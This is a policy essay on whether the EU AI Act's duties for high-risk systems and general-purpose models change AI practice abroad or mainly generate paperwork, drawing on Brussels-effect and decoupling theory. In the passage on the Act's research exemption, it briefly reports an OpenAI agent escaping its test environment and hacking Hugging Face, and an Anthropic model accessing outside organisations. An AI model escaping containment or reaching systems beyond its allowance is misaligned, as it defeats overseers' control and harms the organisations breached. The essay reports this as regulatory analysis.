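# Do EU AI Rules Change Practice Abroad, or Only Paperwork?

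## What the EU's AI rules require and how they reach other countries

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. The rules also bind foreign companies that sell into Europe, and American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest AI models. EU lawmakers hoped the Act would set the pattern for the rest of the world. It is unclear whether it makes AI safer for people outside Europe or only produces more documents about AI.

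On 28 May 2026, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The framework describes how the company handles severe risks from its most capable models, and is written to comply with both the EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. For each model in scope, OpenAI writes up its risk assessment in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which also counts as a "transparency report" in California. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI also promises to update the report if its grounds for calling the risks acceptable weaken.

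That report makes the model safer for a user in Ohio only if it leads OpenAI to do something it would not have done anyway. If OpenAI's testers find a danger while preparing the report and engineers add a safeguard before release, the user in Ohio probably gets the safeguard too. But if OpenAI would have run the same tests and added the same safeguard without the EU's rules, the EU has obtained only a document. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI writes that it has for years tested its models extensively before release and published system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks, with major releases. That suggests it would have done the work anyway, though a company has reasons to say this whether or not the law changed its work. It is also hard to credit the EU with a change that California demanded too.

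### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. For some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, it mainly requires disclosure or labelling. It sets heavier requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

A system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. Annex III covers some uses in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and several other fields. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications.

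Articles 9 to 15 contain the core requirements, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints them with the latest changes marked. They apply, for example, to the provider of a program that ranks job applicants, meaning the firm that develops it and puts it on the market. Throughout the program's life, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the result. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias. The provider must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, supply instructions, and design the program so that a person can oversee and override it. The program must also meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

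Before it is sold, a system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider does this check itself. Biometric systems can need an outside body to do it, and AI inside a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure for that product.

The deployer, here the employer who uses the program, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. Some deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe whom the system will affect, what could go wrong and what they would do about it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports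 that in November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments. Deployers will have to use the final version and report the results to a national authority. A bank that takes the assessment seriously might drop a harmful system because of it, but a bank could also fill in the form and keep using the system. A Brazilian bank that buys the same software for customers in Brazil does not have to do the assessment.

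### Duties for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Its provider has four basic duties under Article 53. The provider must keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

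More duties apply to models with systemic risk, the legal class closest to what the industry calls frontier models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can argue that its model nevertheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other criteria, such as its number of users.

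Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. Article 55 states these duties briefly. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details, and providers may sign and follow it to show compliance. Signatories must submit the model report before release and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

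The high-risk duties depend on how software is used, while the duties for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and this difference affects how far each set might spread beyond the EU. The same software can be high-risk when it sorts job applicants and unregulated when it sorts holiday photographs. The provider of a general-purpose model has the same duties whatever its customers do with the model, and those customers may be anywhere.

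### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun to apply. It postponed those duties but left the schedule for general-purpose models unchanged.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
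| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (the listed uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cooley confirms that the Omnibus did not change the first two dates. The same *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, began enforcement promptly, sending providers its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

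EU legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) stresses that the duties, such as risk management, documentation and conformity assessment, have not changed. However, AI in machinery will mostly come under the EU's machinery law instead, and the Commission must add corresponding safety requirements to that law by August 2028.

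The new timetable also leaves some older products exempt from the high-risk duties. A system already on the EU market when the duties start to apply to its kind stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the EU's text, the exemption covers a type and model, so if one unit is sold in time, identical units sold later are exempt too. A foreign vendor could launch a hiring tool in Europe in November 2027 and go on selling it there unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Vendors update most software often, so how long other products stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as a significant change.

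Evidence of the rules' effects abroad is limited because some duties are recent and others do not yet apply. By December 2026, the duties for general-purpose models had applied for sixteen months, and the Commission had been able to enforce them for four. The main high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone, so anything companies or governments had done about them was in anticipation.

### Three routes out of Europe

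EU rules can affect AI in other countries by direct legal reach, by de facto diffusion and by de jure diffusion.

Article 2 applies the AI Act directly to some companies outside the EU. The amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers companies outside the EU when their system's output is used in the EU. A firm in Pune that screens CVs for a German employer falls under the Act even if the software never leaves India. This second rule applies only to AI systems, so a model's provider comes under the Act by offering the model in the EU.

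The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The limits of the research exemption are now in dispute. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating both companies, and writes that lawyers consider testing to be beyond the Act's reach. If they are right, EU law has little direct control over what happens inside a laboratory before release, when developers make many of their decisions about safety.

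Diffusion requires a change for people the EU rule does not cover, so none of this is diffusion yet. A US lab that sends a report to Brussels is obeying a law that binds it, much like a US carmaker that fits European headlamps to the cars it ships to Rotterdam but changes nothing for drivers in Ohio.

De facto diffusion means that companies themselves apply EU rules to people or products outside the rules' scope. For example, an EU directive of 2022 required USB-C sockets on phones sold in Europe, and Apple then put them on new iPhones everywhere. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set global standards without a treaty, because companies want to sell in its market.

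De jure diffusion occurs when other countries write EU-style rules into their own law. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act*, a survey of possible Brussels effects, cites Chile as a case. It treats international agreements and technical standards as a separate channel, though these too take effect through national laws or company practice. It also calls the Act's direct legal reach "de jure", but the label is clearer if kept for foreign legislation, because the EU can enforce its own Act against a company abroad, while enforcing a copy is up to the government that passed it.

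### Telling substance from paperwork

An EU rule changes practice abroad if it leads someone there to build, test, secure, release or use an AI system differently. Paperwork means new policies, reports or statutes that leave the system and its use as they were. To tell the two apart, one can look for a rule's effects at four levels: written policy, procedure, practice and outcome.

Suppose a vendor in Chicago sells the hiring program described above and adopts a written policy that the program must treat applicants fairly. It may then set up a procedure that requires a bias test and a manager's signature before any version ships. Practice changes when staff run the test on the American version, find that the program marks down older applicants, and retrain it. The outcome changes when older people in Chicago get interviews they would otherwise have missed.

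The policy alone is paperwork, and so is a foreign statute that nobody applies. A procedure could be paperwork or substance, depending on whether the manager ever withholds the signature. A change in practice is clearly substance. Outcomes matter most to the people affected, but they are the hardest to trace to a rule, since hiring also changes with the labour market, domestic discrimination law and software updates. At every level, a change counts as an effect of the rule only if it would not have happened otherwise, and companies seldom publish what they would have done without the rule.

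A single document can contain a written policy but lack much of the procedure for carrying it out, as OpenAI's framework does for harmful manipulation. The Code of Practice lists this risk, which includes the use of a model for influence operations, among those that signatories must assess, and OpenAI includes it as one of four risk categories. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI may well be right about that.

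Anthropic, another US lab, likewise keeps its legal document separate from its own safety policy. *Voluntary Commitments* describes a framework for complying with California's law and other regulation, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy that remains voluntary and may go further than the law. The split could mean that practice was already stricter than the law, or that the legal document has no influence on the engineers.

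This doubt applies less to rules that providers cannot meet with a policy document alone. The Omnibus added one such rule along with the delays, a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has also covered general image generators that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. EU legislators name filters and refusal training (training a model to turn down certain requests) as possible safeguards.

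Some documents fall between paperwork and substance because they let an outsider check the work. A report that only asserts that a model is safe changes nothing. If it gives the tests, the results and the threshold at which the company would have held the model back, a regulator or a rival can find mistakes, and the company knows this when it decides how carefully to test. The AI Office can demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that this still misses something important, because providers do not have to disclose, as judgments, what they mean by "safe", which evaluation they treat as conclusive and when they stop testing. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners make the related complaint that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and say that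 the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

Who can read such a document also matters. OpenAI publishes its summaries of training content on a help page titled *EU AI Act*, which people outside the EU can read as easily as people inside it. The same page offers model documentation on request, under a heading about support for EU customers.

### The GDPR as precedent

Most expectations about the AI Act's influence abroad come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to collect or use information about a person. People can see the data an organisation holds on them, correct it and in many cases have it deleted. Organisations must report serious data breaches to a regulator, normally within 72 hours, and fines can reach 4% of a company's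 worldwide annual turnover. Like the AI Act, the GDPR binds some companies outside the EU. It covers those that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It also appeared to spread by both kinds of diffusion. Large US companies promised to extend some or all of its protections to users worldwide, and many governments passed similar laws, partly in the hope of an adequacy decision, a Commission ruling that lets personal data flow freely to their country. After more than eight years, there is evidence of how much of this changed practice. The comparison with the AI Act is imperfect because a company can often sort personal data by where the person lives, whereas a frontier lab usually trains one model for everybody.

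## The case that companies will carry the rules abroad

On the most hopeful view of the AI Act, a lab that trains one model for everybody will build it to the strictest rules that bind the lab anywhere, which will often be the EU's. People in Ohio and São Paulo would then get a model that meets a European standard their local laws don't require.

The general argument predates the Act. It is the theory of the "Brussels effect", which Bradford set out in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Many companies would prefer laxer rules than the EU's, but they would lose too much by leaving Europe. Foreign governments can do little about it either. If a government passes a laxer law, nothing changes for a company that already meets the EU's, and if it passes a stricter one, it ends up with even more regulation than it wanted to avoid. On this view, the effect can survive open hostility from Washington. Nor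 does the EU have to seek influence abroad, since Bradford thinks it wrote most of its rules to hold its single market together and gained that influence as a by-product.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, applies the argument to the AI Act. The writer expects many global companies to find it too complex, risky and expensive to run separate AI governance systems for different markets, and notes that companies outside Europe already cite the Act in their disclosures.

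### Bradford's five conditions

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford argues that markets spread an EU rule abroad only under five conditions: the EU has a large market, it has the capacity to regulate, its rules are strict, what it regulates cannot easily move elsewhere, and companies cannot easily make a separate version for other markets.

A company will adapt to a market's rules if access is worth more than the cost of adapting, which makes the decision depend on how much it sells there compared with elsewhere. An EU directive on scrapped cars changed what Japanese and Korean carmakers did, because they sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on US carmakers, who sold almost none there. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more and cite estimates that the draft AI Act would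 add between 6% and 17% to the cost of developing a high-risk system. A large US developer would probably pay that to keep its European customers. Siegmann and Anderljung expected less effect on the big Chinese technology companies, most of which sold little outside China at the time.

Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The EU has the legal power, since the most serious breaches of the AI Act can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure that there would be enough staff. The Commission had estimated that each member state would need between one and 25 extra people to enforce the Act.

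The rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere, at least on some points. A company that meets the strictest standard meets the others too, provided they do not conflict. When two jurisdictions are each stricter on different points, a company that cannot sell a different version in each may follow both sets of rules, and so do more than either regulator requires. OpenAI's framework, written for the EU and California together, looks like an example. The US federal government has moved away from regulating AI, which Bradford (2025) called an opportunity for Europe to lead.

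An inelastic target is one that cannot easily move out of the regulator's reach. If the EU taxed financial trades heavily, traders could move them to New York, but consumers will not leave the EU to avoid a food safety rule. Most of the AI Act works like the food rule. A vendor that sells hiring software to German employers cannot avoid the Act by moving its office to Delaware, because the Act applies to what it sells in Germany. But Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a manufacturer could build its next factory outside Europe if rules on AI in machinery became too expensive, and that developers could launch products elsewhere first and bring them to the EU later.

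The first four conditions only give the EU power over what companies do in Europe. For a rule to spread, production must also be indivisible, meaning that a company cannot keep separate standards for separate markets, or cannot do so cheaply. Bradford distinguishes three reasons for this:

- **Legal.** In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and the US authorities had cleared the deal, but two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another.
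- **Technical.** Google had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe, so it adjusted its operations worldwide to EU privacy rules.
- **Economic.** Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the product. For many manufacturers, one production process costs less than two.

Companies don't carry EU rules abroad when they can cheaply follow different rules in different places. For example, a US firm with an office in Paris gives its staff there the holidays that European law requires, but gives its staff in Ohio no more than before.

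How hard it is to split an AI product depends on how early in development the European version has to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call this point the fork. A rule that requires different training data forces an early fork, so the company must train and maintain two models. The fork comes late if the rule only requires a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, which the company can show just to visitors with European internet addresses. Tesla forked late when European rules on driver assistance tightened, cutting back Autopilot there with a software update and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. Bradford adds that technical barriers to splitting products may not last, since companies have a reason to invent ways around them.

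### How this differs from Vogel's California effect

Bradford built on an idea from the political scientist David Vogel. In the 1990s many critics of globalisation feared that free trade would push countries to weaken their standards. Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that under certain conditions trade can instead strengthen consumer and environmental protection, as he and Kagan recall in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*. He called this the California effect, after the state whose market was large enough to pull other US states towards its strict standards. Exporters adapt to the strict market's rules and then lobby for the same rules at home, so that domestic rivals bear the cost too.

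Vogel's effect thus ends in a new law in the exporting country. Bradford mainly argues that company behaviour can change while the law at home stays the same, as she says happened in the US with competition, privacy and food safety. She treats lobbying as a possible second step that turns de facto diffusion into de jure diffusion.

If US companies successfully lobby for a law like the EU's, the user in Ohio gains protection that American authorities can enforce. If the companies merely find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere, the protection lasts only while that remains cheaper.

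Some evidence supports Vogel's mechanism outside environmental law. Greenhill and co-authors found that labour rights in exporting countries depended much more on how well their trading partners protected such rights than on how open the countries were to trade overall. There is little evidence that companies have successfully lobbied for EU rules abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung found one clear case, a European scheme for environmental management that companies helped turn into an international standard. They also noted that the heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for a US privacy law after the GDPR took effect, but they could not tell how much real lobbying followed.

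### The company's choice as a formula

Suppose a company has decided to stay in the EU and has built a version of its product that complies with EU law. It can sell that version everywhere, or it can keep a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profit outside the EU under each plan. With one version, the company earns foreign revenue from the compliant product and pays whatever compliance costs for each additional customer. With two, it earns revenue from the non-compliant product, but it must meet local rules separately and maintain both versions. Rearranged, their comparison says that the company extends the EU standard worldwide when

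*E* < *D* + *B*

*E* is the added cost of extending the standard to customers outside the EU. *D* is the differentiation cost of keeping one version or procedure for Europe and another for everywhere else. *B* is any gain abroad, for example from customers who pay more for a product they trust. *B* is negative if compliance makes the product less attractive.

The formula omits the cost of developing the compliant version because the company pays it under either plan. An expensive rule can therefore spread as easily as a cheap one, as long as the company stays in the EU. The formula also assumes that any product complying with EU law complies with every other country's laws.

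Two examples with invented figures illustrate the choice. In the first, a lab must test each new model for dangerous abilities before selling it in the EU. The test costs €5 million, and repairing the faults it reveals costs another €2 million. The lab pays this €7 million once, however many people use the model. Offering the repaired model outside Europe costs nothing more, so *E* is zero. Keeping the unrepaired model in service for everyone else would cost €3 million in extra maintenance (*D*). Foreign customers notice no difference, so *B* is zero. Because *E* is less than *D* + *B*, the lab gives everyone the repaired model. But if the repair made the model so cautious that the lab lost €4 million in foreign sales, *D* + *B* would fall to minus €1 million, and the lab would keep two versions.

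In the second example, a recruitment firm uses AI to screen one million job applications a year in the EU and four million elsewhere. The Act does not require a person to review every decision, but the firm chooses to meet its duty of human oversight that way, at €2 per decision. Extending the reviews worldwide would cost €8 million a year (*E*). It would save the €200,000 cost of sorting applications by country (*D*), and foreign employers would pay €1 million more in total for reviewed decisions (*B*). Because the added cost far exceeds this combined €1.2 million, the firm reviews only its European decisions. It would extend the reviews only if each cost less than 30 cents.

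Companies should therefore tend to extend duties with a fixed cost abroad and confine those with a cost per use to Europe, though the other two terms can outweigh this tendency. A chatbot notice costs almost nothing either to extend or to confine to Europe, so the outcome depends on whether customers elsewhere like it. A single duty can also involve both kinds of cost. A vendor designs an override button once and may as well include it everywhere, but somebody has to pay the person who watches the system and decides when to press it, so a Brazilian employer could receive the button without having anyone to do that job.

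### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the Commission's April 2021 draft of the Act. They expected parts of it to spread de facto, especially through large US technology companies with high-risk systems. The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk under the draft, and many of those were for government use.

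| Part of the draft Act | Expected de facto diffusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other regulated products | Likely, where the requirements are new | Makers of medical devices usually sell one product worldwide, and repeating safety studies for a second is expensive |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | International platforms are costly to split, but employers in different regions may want different systems |
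| Biometric and legal software | Possible | Buyers of sensitive technology may see EU compliance as a sign of quality |
| Credit scoring, education, policing and infrastructure | Unlikely | Suppliers and rules are mostly national or regional |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Training a second model is expensive |
| Notices on chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some, but weak | They are cheap to confine to Europe, so reputation decides |
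| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Companies can withdraw the product from the EU alone |

The hiring forecast draws on Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings. Engler expected only a limited Brussels effect overall, but argued that a platform such as LinkedIn, which recommends candidates and places job advertisements across borders, would be especially likely to keep one system for all its markets. Siegmann and Anderljung agreed for cases where compliance meant rebuilding the system, but thought a company could make shallower changes only in Europe.

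Among the individual requirements for high-risk systems, they also expected documentation to spread, because a company that has written it for Europe can give it to customers elsewhere, and few will object. The requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity looked promising too, since improvements to an underlying model reach everyone who uses it. Better training data could spread for the same reason. But the draft required providers to take account of the geographical setting in which a system would be used. If regulators read this as a demand for European training data, companies would need a separate model for Europe.

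They are less settled on risk management and monitoring after sale. At one point they expect a company to need more staff if it extends these duties worldwide, and at another they call monitoring mostly a fixed cost. Both can be right, depending on how much of the work software does. They also describe an indirect effect. If a company's European checks reveal a fault, it may feel compelled to fix the fault in the United States too, because a court there could ask why it ignored a known problem. The same worry might lead a company to keep its European product separate, so that a fault found there would be weak evidence of faults in its other products.

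They thought the requirements for high-risk systems had the best chance of de jure diffusion. Governments may disagree about which systems are risky, but any government that regulates them must decide what their makers have to do, and the EU had a detailed list ready. Other countries could copy the list directly or adopt it through international standards bodies. They expected copying mainly in smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. They thought China was more likely than the US federal government to borrow from the Act, though they did not expect it to restrict its own surveillance. They were unsure about the bans and the disclosure rules, and noted that California had passed a law on disclosing bots in 2018, before the EU. They also warned that a similar law abroad does not prove EU influence, since two governments may react to the same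 problem in the same way.

### What has changed since the draft

Some of these forecasts concern draft rules that were later changed. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which developers called impossible. The final Act requires this only as far as possible, so companies have less reason to avoid the European market or build a special product for it. The final Act kept the sentence about geographical setting, so the doubt about local data remains.

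Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules were likely to spread abroad for several products, including machinery, but since the Omnibus, machinery mostly falls under a separate EU law. While that change was still a proposal, Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Ratchet* (2026) cited a law firm's warning that it could fragment the rules without reducing bureaucracy.

The bans have changed too. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a ban to spread mainly where a company could alter its product to comply and sell the altered product everywhere. The Omnibus's ban on non-consensual sexual images meets that condition, because an image generator's provider can add safeguards and stay on the market.

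The rules for general-purpose models changed the most between the 2021 draft and the final Act. The draft contained no duties for these models, so Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast depend on whether the law would cover them and whether compliance would require changes early in development, such as in training. The final Act does cover them, and much of the cost of evaluating a model and reducing its risks arises once per model. How labs will comply is less certain. They could retrain a model to remove a danger, which would change it for every user, or put a filter in front of it that they can switch on only for Europeans.

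## The case that documents will spread but protection will not

A written risk policy is even easier to use worldwide than a repaired model. The lab pays its lawyers once and posts the policy online for readers in every country. Some sceptics of the AI Act's influence expect companies abroad to adopt EU-style policies and reports, and governments to set up EU-style authorities, while the AI systems that people encounter stay much as they were. Sociologists had a theory of how this happens long before anyone regulated AI.

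### Why policies and daily work drift apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, programmes and written procedures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them. A firm with a safety department looks responsible and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer. Theories of the time held that organisations have these structures to coordinate the work, but researchers who studied real organisations kept finding that staff broke the rules and that many decisions led to nothing.

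General rules often fit particular jobs badly, though. Following every rule would make a firm less efficient, but openly ignoring them would damage its reputation. Many organisations therefore keep the formal structure but let daily work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They set vague goals, count activity instead of results, and reduce inspection to a formality. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and government agencies tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because a real inspection could embarrass everyone involved.

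This can happen without dishonesty, but only where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan expect efficiency to decide who succeeds where customers can easily evaluate the output. Their examples of output that is hard to evaluate are schools and research units, and AI safety probably belongs with them. An employer soon notices if a hiring program is slow, but would need many applications and a reason to look before noticing that it marks down older applicants.

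Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and sociology at Berkeley, extended this idea to the courts. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers had to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argued that judges gradually came to accept these structures as compliance, so employers shaped the law that was meant to constrain them.

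Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, tested this on 989 US federal court opinions from 1967 to 1999. They counted how often judges treated the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence against discrimination without asking whether it worked. Each policy or procedure accepted this way cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, nearly as much as a finding that the policy was adequate (about 70%). By the end of the 1990s, judges did this in about a third of opinions. Some of these employees may have had weak cases, which gave judges little reason to look closely. However, the pattern held among opinions by the same judge, and in a type of ruling where judges may not draw inferences against the employee.

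Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, found a similar process in the privacy programmes of technology companies. One former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered Google to have outside assessors examine its privacy programme. In the public version of the first assessment, they concluded that Google's privacy controls worked, and the evidence they cited was Google's own statements. Waldman spoke to the former employee in 2016, before the GDPR applied, so the remark doesn't show how companies responded to that law. But the GDPR relies on many of the same tools. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* describes one of them, the privacy impact assessment, as a performance that regulators and companies have repeated until it is taken for privacy law itself.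 The same description would fit a bank that fills in the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment and changes nothing.

### How well the theory fits the AI Act

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, reviewing Edelman's book, identified three factors that lead to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. All three apply to the AI Act. It requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", and the technical standards that would make such phrases precise were not ready in time. It sets no maximum error rate for a hiring program. Intermediaries already interpret the Act, and some of them are software. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes automated tools that have emerged as a cheap option for small firms and individual developers without legal expertise.

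There is some early evidence of how developers respond. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers worldwide share AI models, as it stood in early September 2026. Of 1,394 documentation pages that mentioned the Act, 1,128 (about 81%) did so mostly through short statements about who was responsible for compliance, without explaining how anyone achieved it. This count misses developers who document compliance without naming the Act. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), developers rated the value of the Act's technical documentation, apart from compliance, as "negligible". They were less dismissive of some other duties, which served goals they shared or matched what they already did.

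Bradford's market mechanism does nothing to prevent documents from spreading abroad without protection. Under Siegmann and Anderljung's formula, companies are more likely to extend whatever is cheap to extend abroad, which can be a safeguard or just a document.

A company can also extend abroad only what it does in Europe. Suppose a vendor's tests show that its hiring program marks down older applicants. Retraining the program would cost €1 million, while a consultant would charge €50,000 to write a file arguing that the difference is small and that the instructions warn employers about it. If the regulator would accept either, the vendor has a strong reason to buy the file. If it does, and sells one product everywhere, employers in Chicago and São Paulo will get the same unrepaired program as employers in Munich, along with the same file.

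Language models are making such files even easier to produce. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models judge compliance with the Act, used documentation written by a language model. The model worked from a passage of the Act, a short description of an AI system, and a profile of how far the system was supposed to comply. A provider could produce documentation the same way without examining its system at all.

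### Governments that copy the form

States can also decouple policy from practice. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) asked why so many governments still struggled to police, teach or collect taxes after decades of expensive reform. Part of their answer is "isomorphic mimicry", in which governments hide their institutions' lack of function by copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also argue in a book chapter that appearance comes to substitute for performance.

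Foreign donors often encourage this. According to Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps*, donors find it more attractive to measure money spent and reforms adopted than to create the conditions for something new to work. Pritchett and colleagues describe a second danger, "premature load bearing", in which a new agency receives tasks far beyond its abilities and discredits the reform by failing at them.

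A country could pass an AI law with EU-style risk categories and open an AI authority within a year or two. Finding engineers who can tell whether a vendor's bias test is sound would take much longer. Until then, the authority can register systems and collect documents, but it has to take the vendor's word that the documents are accurate.

Pritchett and colleagues accept that copying works for problems with a universal technical solution, such as a cheap vaccine. It fails where officials have to use their judgment case by case, as teachers do. AI rules address both kinds of problem. A filter that stops an image generator from undressing real people should work about as well in Nigeria as in France. Checking whether an employer properly supervises its hiring software takes judgment, and a copied statute does little to help an official do it.

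In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, goes further. It calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and urges poorer countries not to copy them. Its evidence comes mostly from the GDPR. Kenya's data protection authority, for example, reported a 76% shortfall in resources, while Cape Verde's issued more than 1,300 permits for data transfers in 2022 but no fines. Copied rules can also favour foreign firms. Brazil's privacy law created demand for privacy technology, and in 2021 the number of Western suppliers there rose from none to 17, compared with four Brazilian suppliers.

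ITIF's point about capacity supports the paperwork view, and Cape Verde's permits are a good example of it. Its broader claims about economic harm are weaker. It cites a study in which restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR applied only from May 2018. It also writes as if the GDPR required companies to store data locally, when the law restricts transfers out of the EU but has no general requirement for local storage. ITIF's case against regulating large platforms relies partly on studies that Google, Meta and Amazon published about their own economic impact. And a government whose regulator has barely a quarter of the resources it needs could fund the regulator instead of dropping the law.

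### When full compliance still protects too little

Some legal scholars also worry that even if companies comply sincerely with the Act, in Europe and elsewhere, people might still get little protection for their rights.

The EU's treaties give it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so lawmakers relied mainly on its power to harmonise the single market and modelled the AI Act on product-safety law. Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a pressure cooker, since engineers can estimate how often the lid will fail and how badly it will burn someone. The indignity of losing a job to a program that cannot give a reason is much harder to quantify. Small harms that add up are also easy to miss. If a hundred employers use the same program and each turns away the same applicant, no single rejection looks serious, but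 the applicant cannot find work.

The Act also lets providers and private standards bodies decide much of how rights are translated into software, and few outsiders can follow the standards bodies' technical discussions. If the Act spreads, foreign buyers may take compliance with it as proof that a system respects people's rights, and developers may neglect whatever the standards leave out. Other governments are free to base their laws directly on rights, but those short of technical experts may copy the EU's approach anyway, including the limits that only the EU's treaties made necessary.

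In this argument, the vendor does test and repair its product, so more than paperwork changes. But the Act leaves people abroad worse off only if it displaces something better. In a country with no AI rules, a product-safety check takes nothing away. The risk is greater in a country that was about to let people challenge automated decisions in court but adopts an EU-style law instead.

### How paperwork can turn into practice

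Documents can also change the work they describe. Once a vendor in Chicago has recorded that its program marks down older applicants, selling the program unchanged becomes riskier, because a rejected applicant's lawyer may find the record. The vendor also needs someone who understands bias testing to produce the record, and that person may push to fix the program. Meyer and Rowan themselves noted that people who commit to an organisation's official façade often also commit to making things work behind it.

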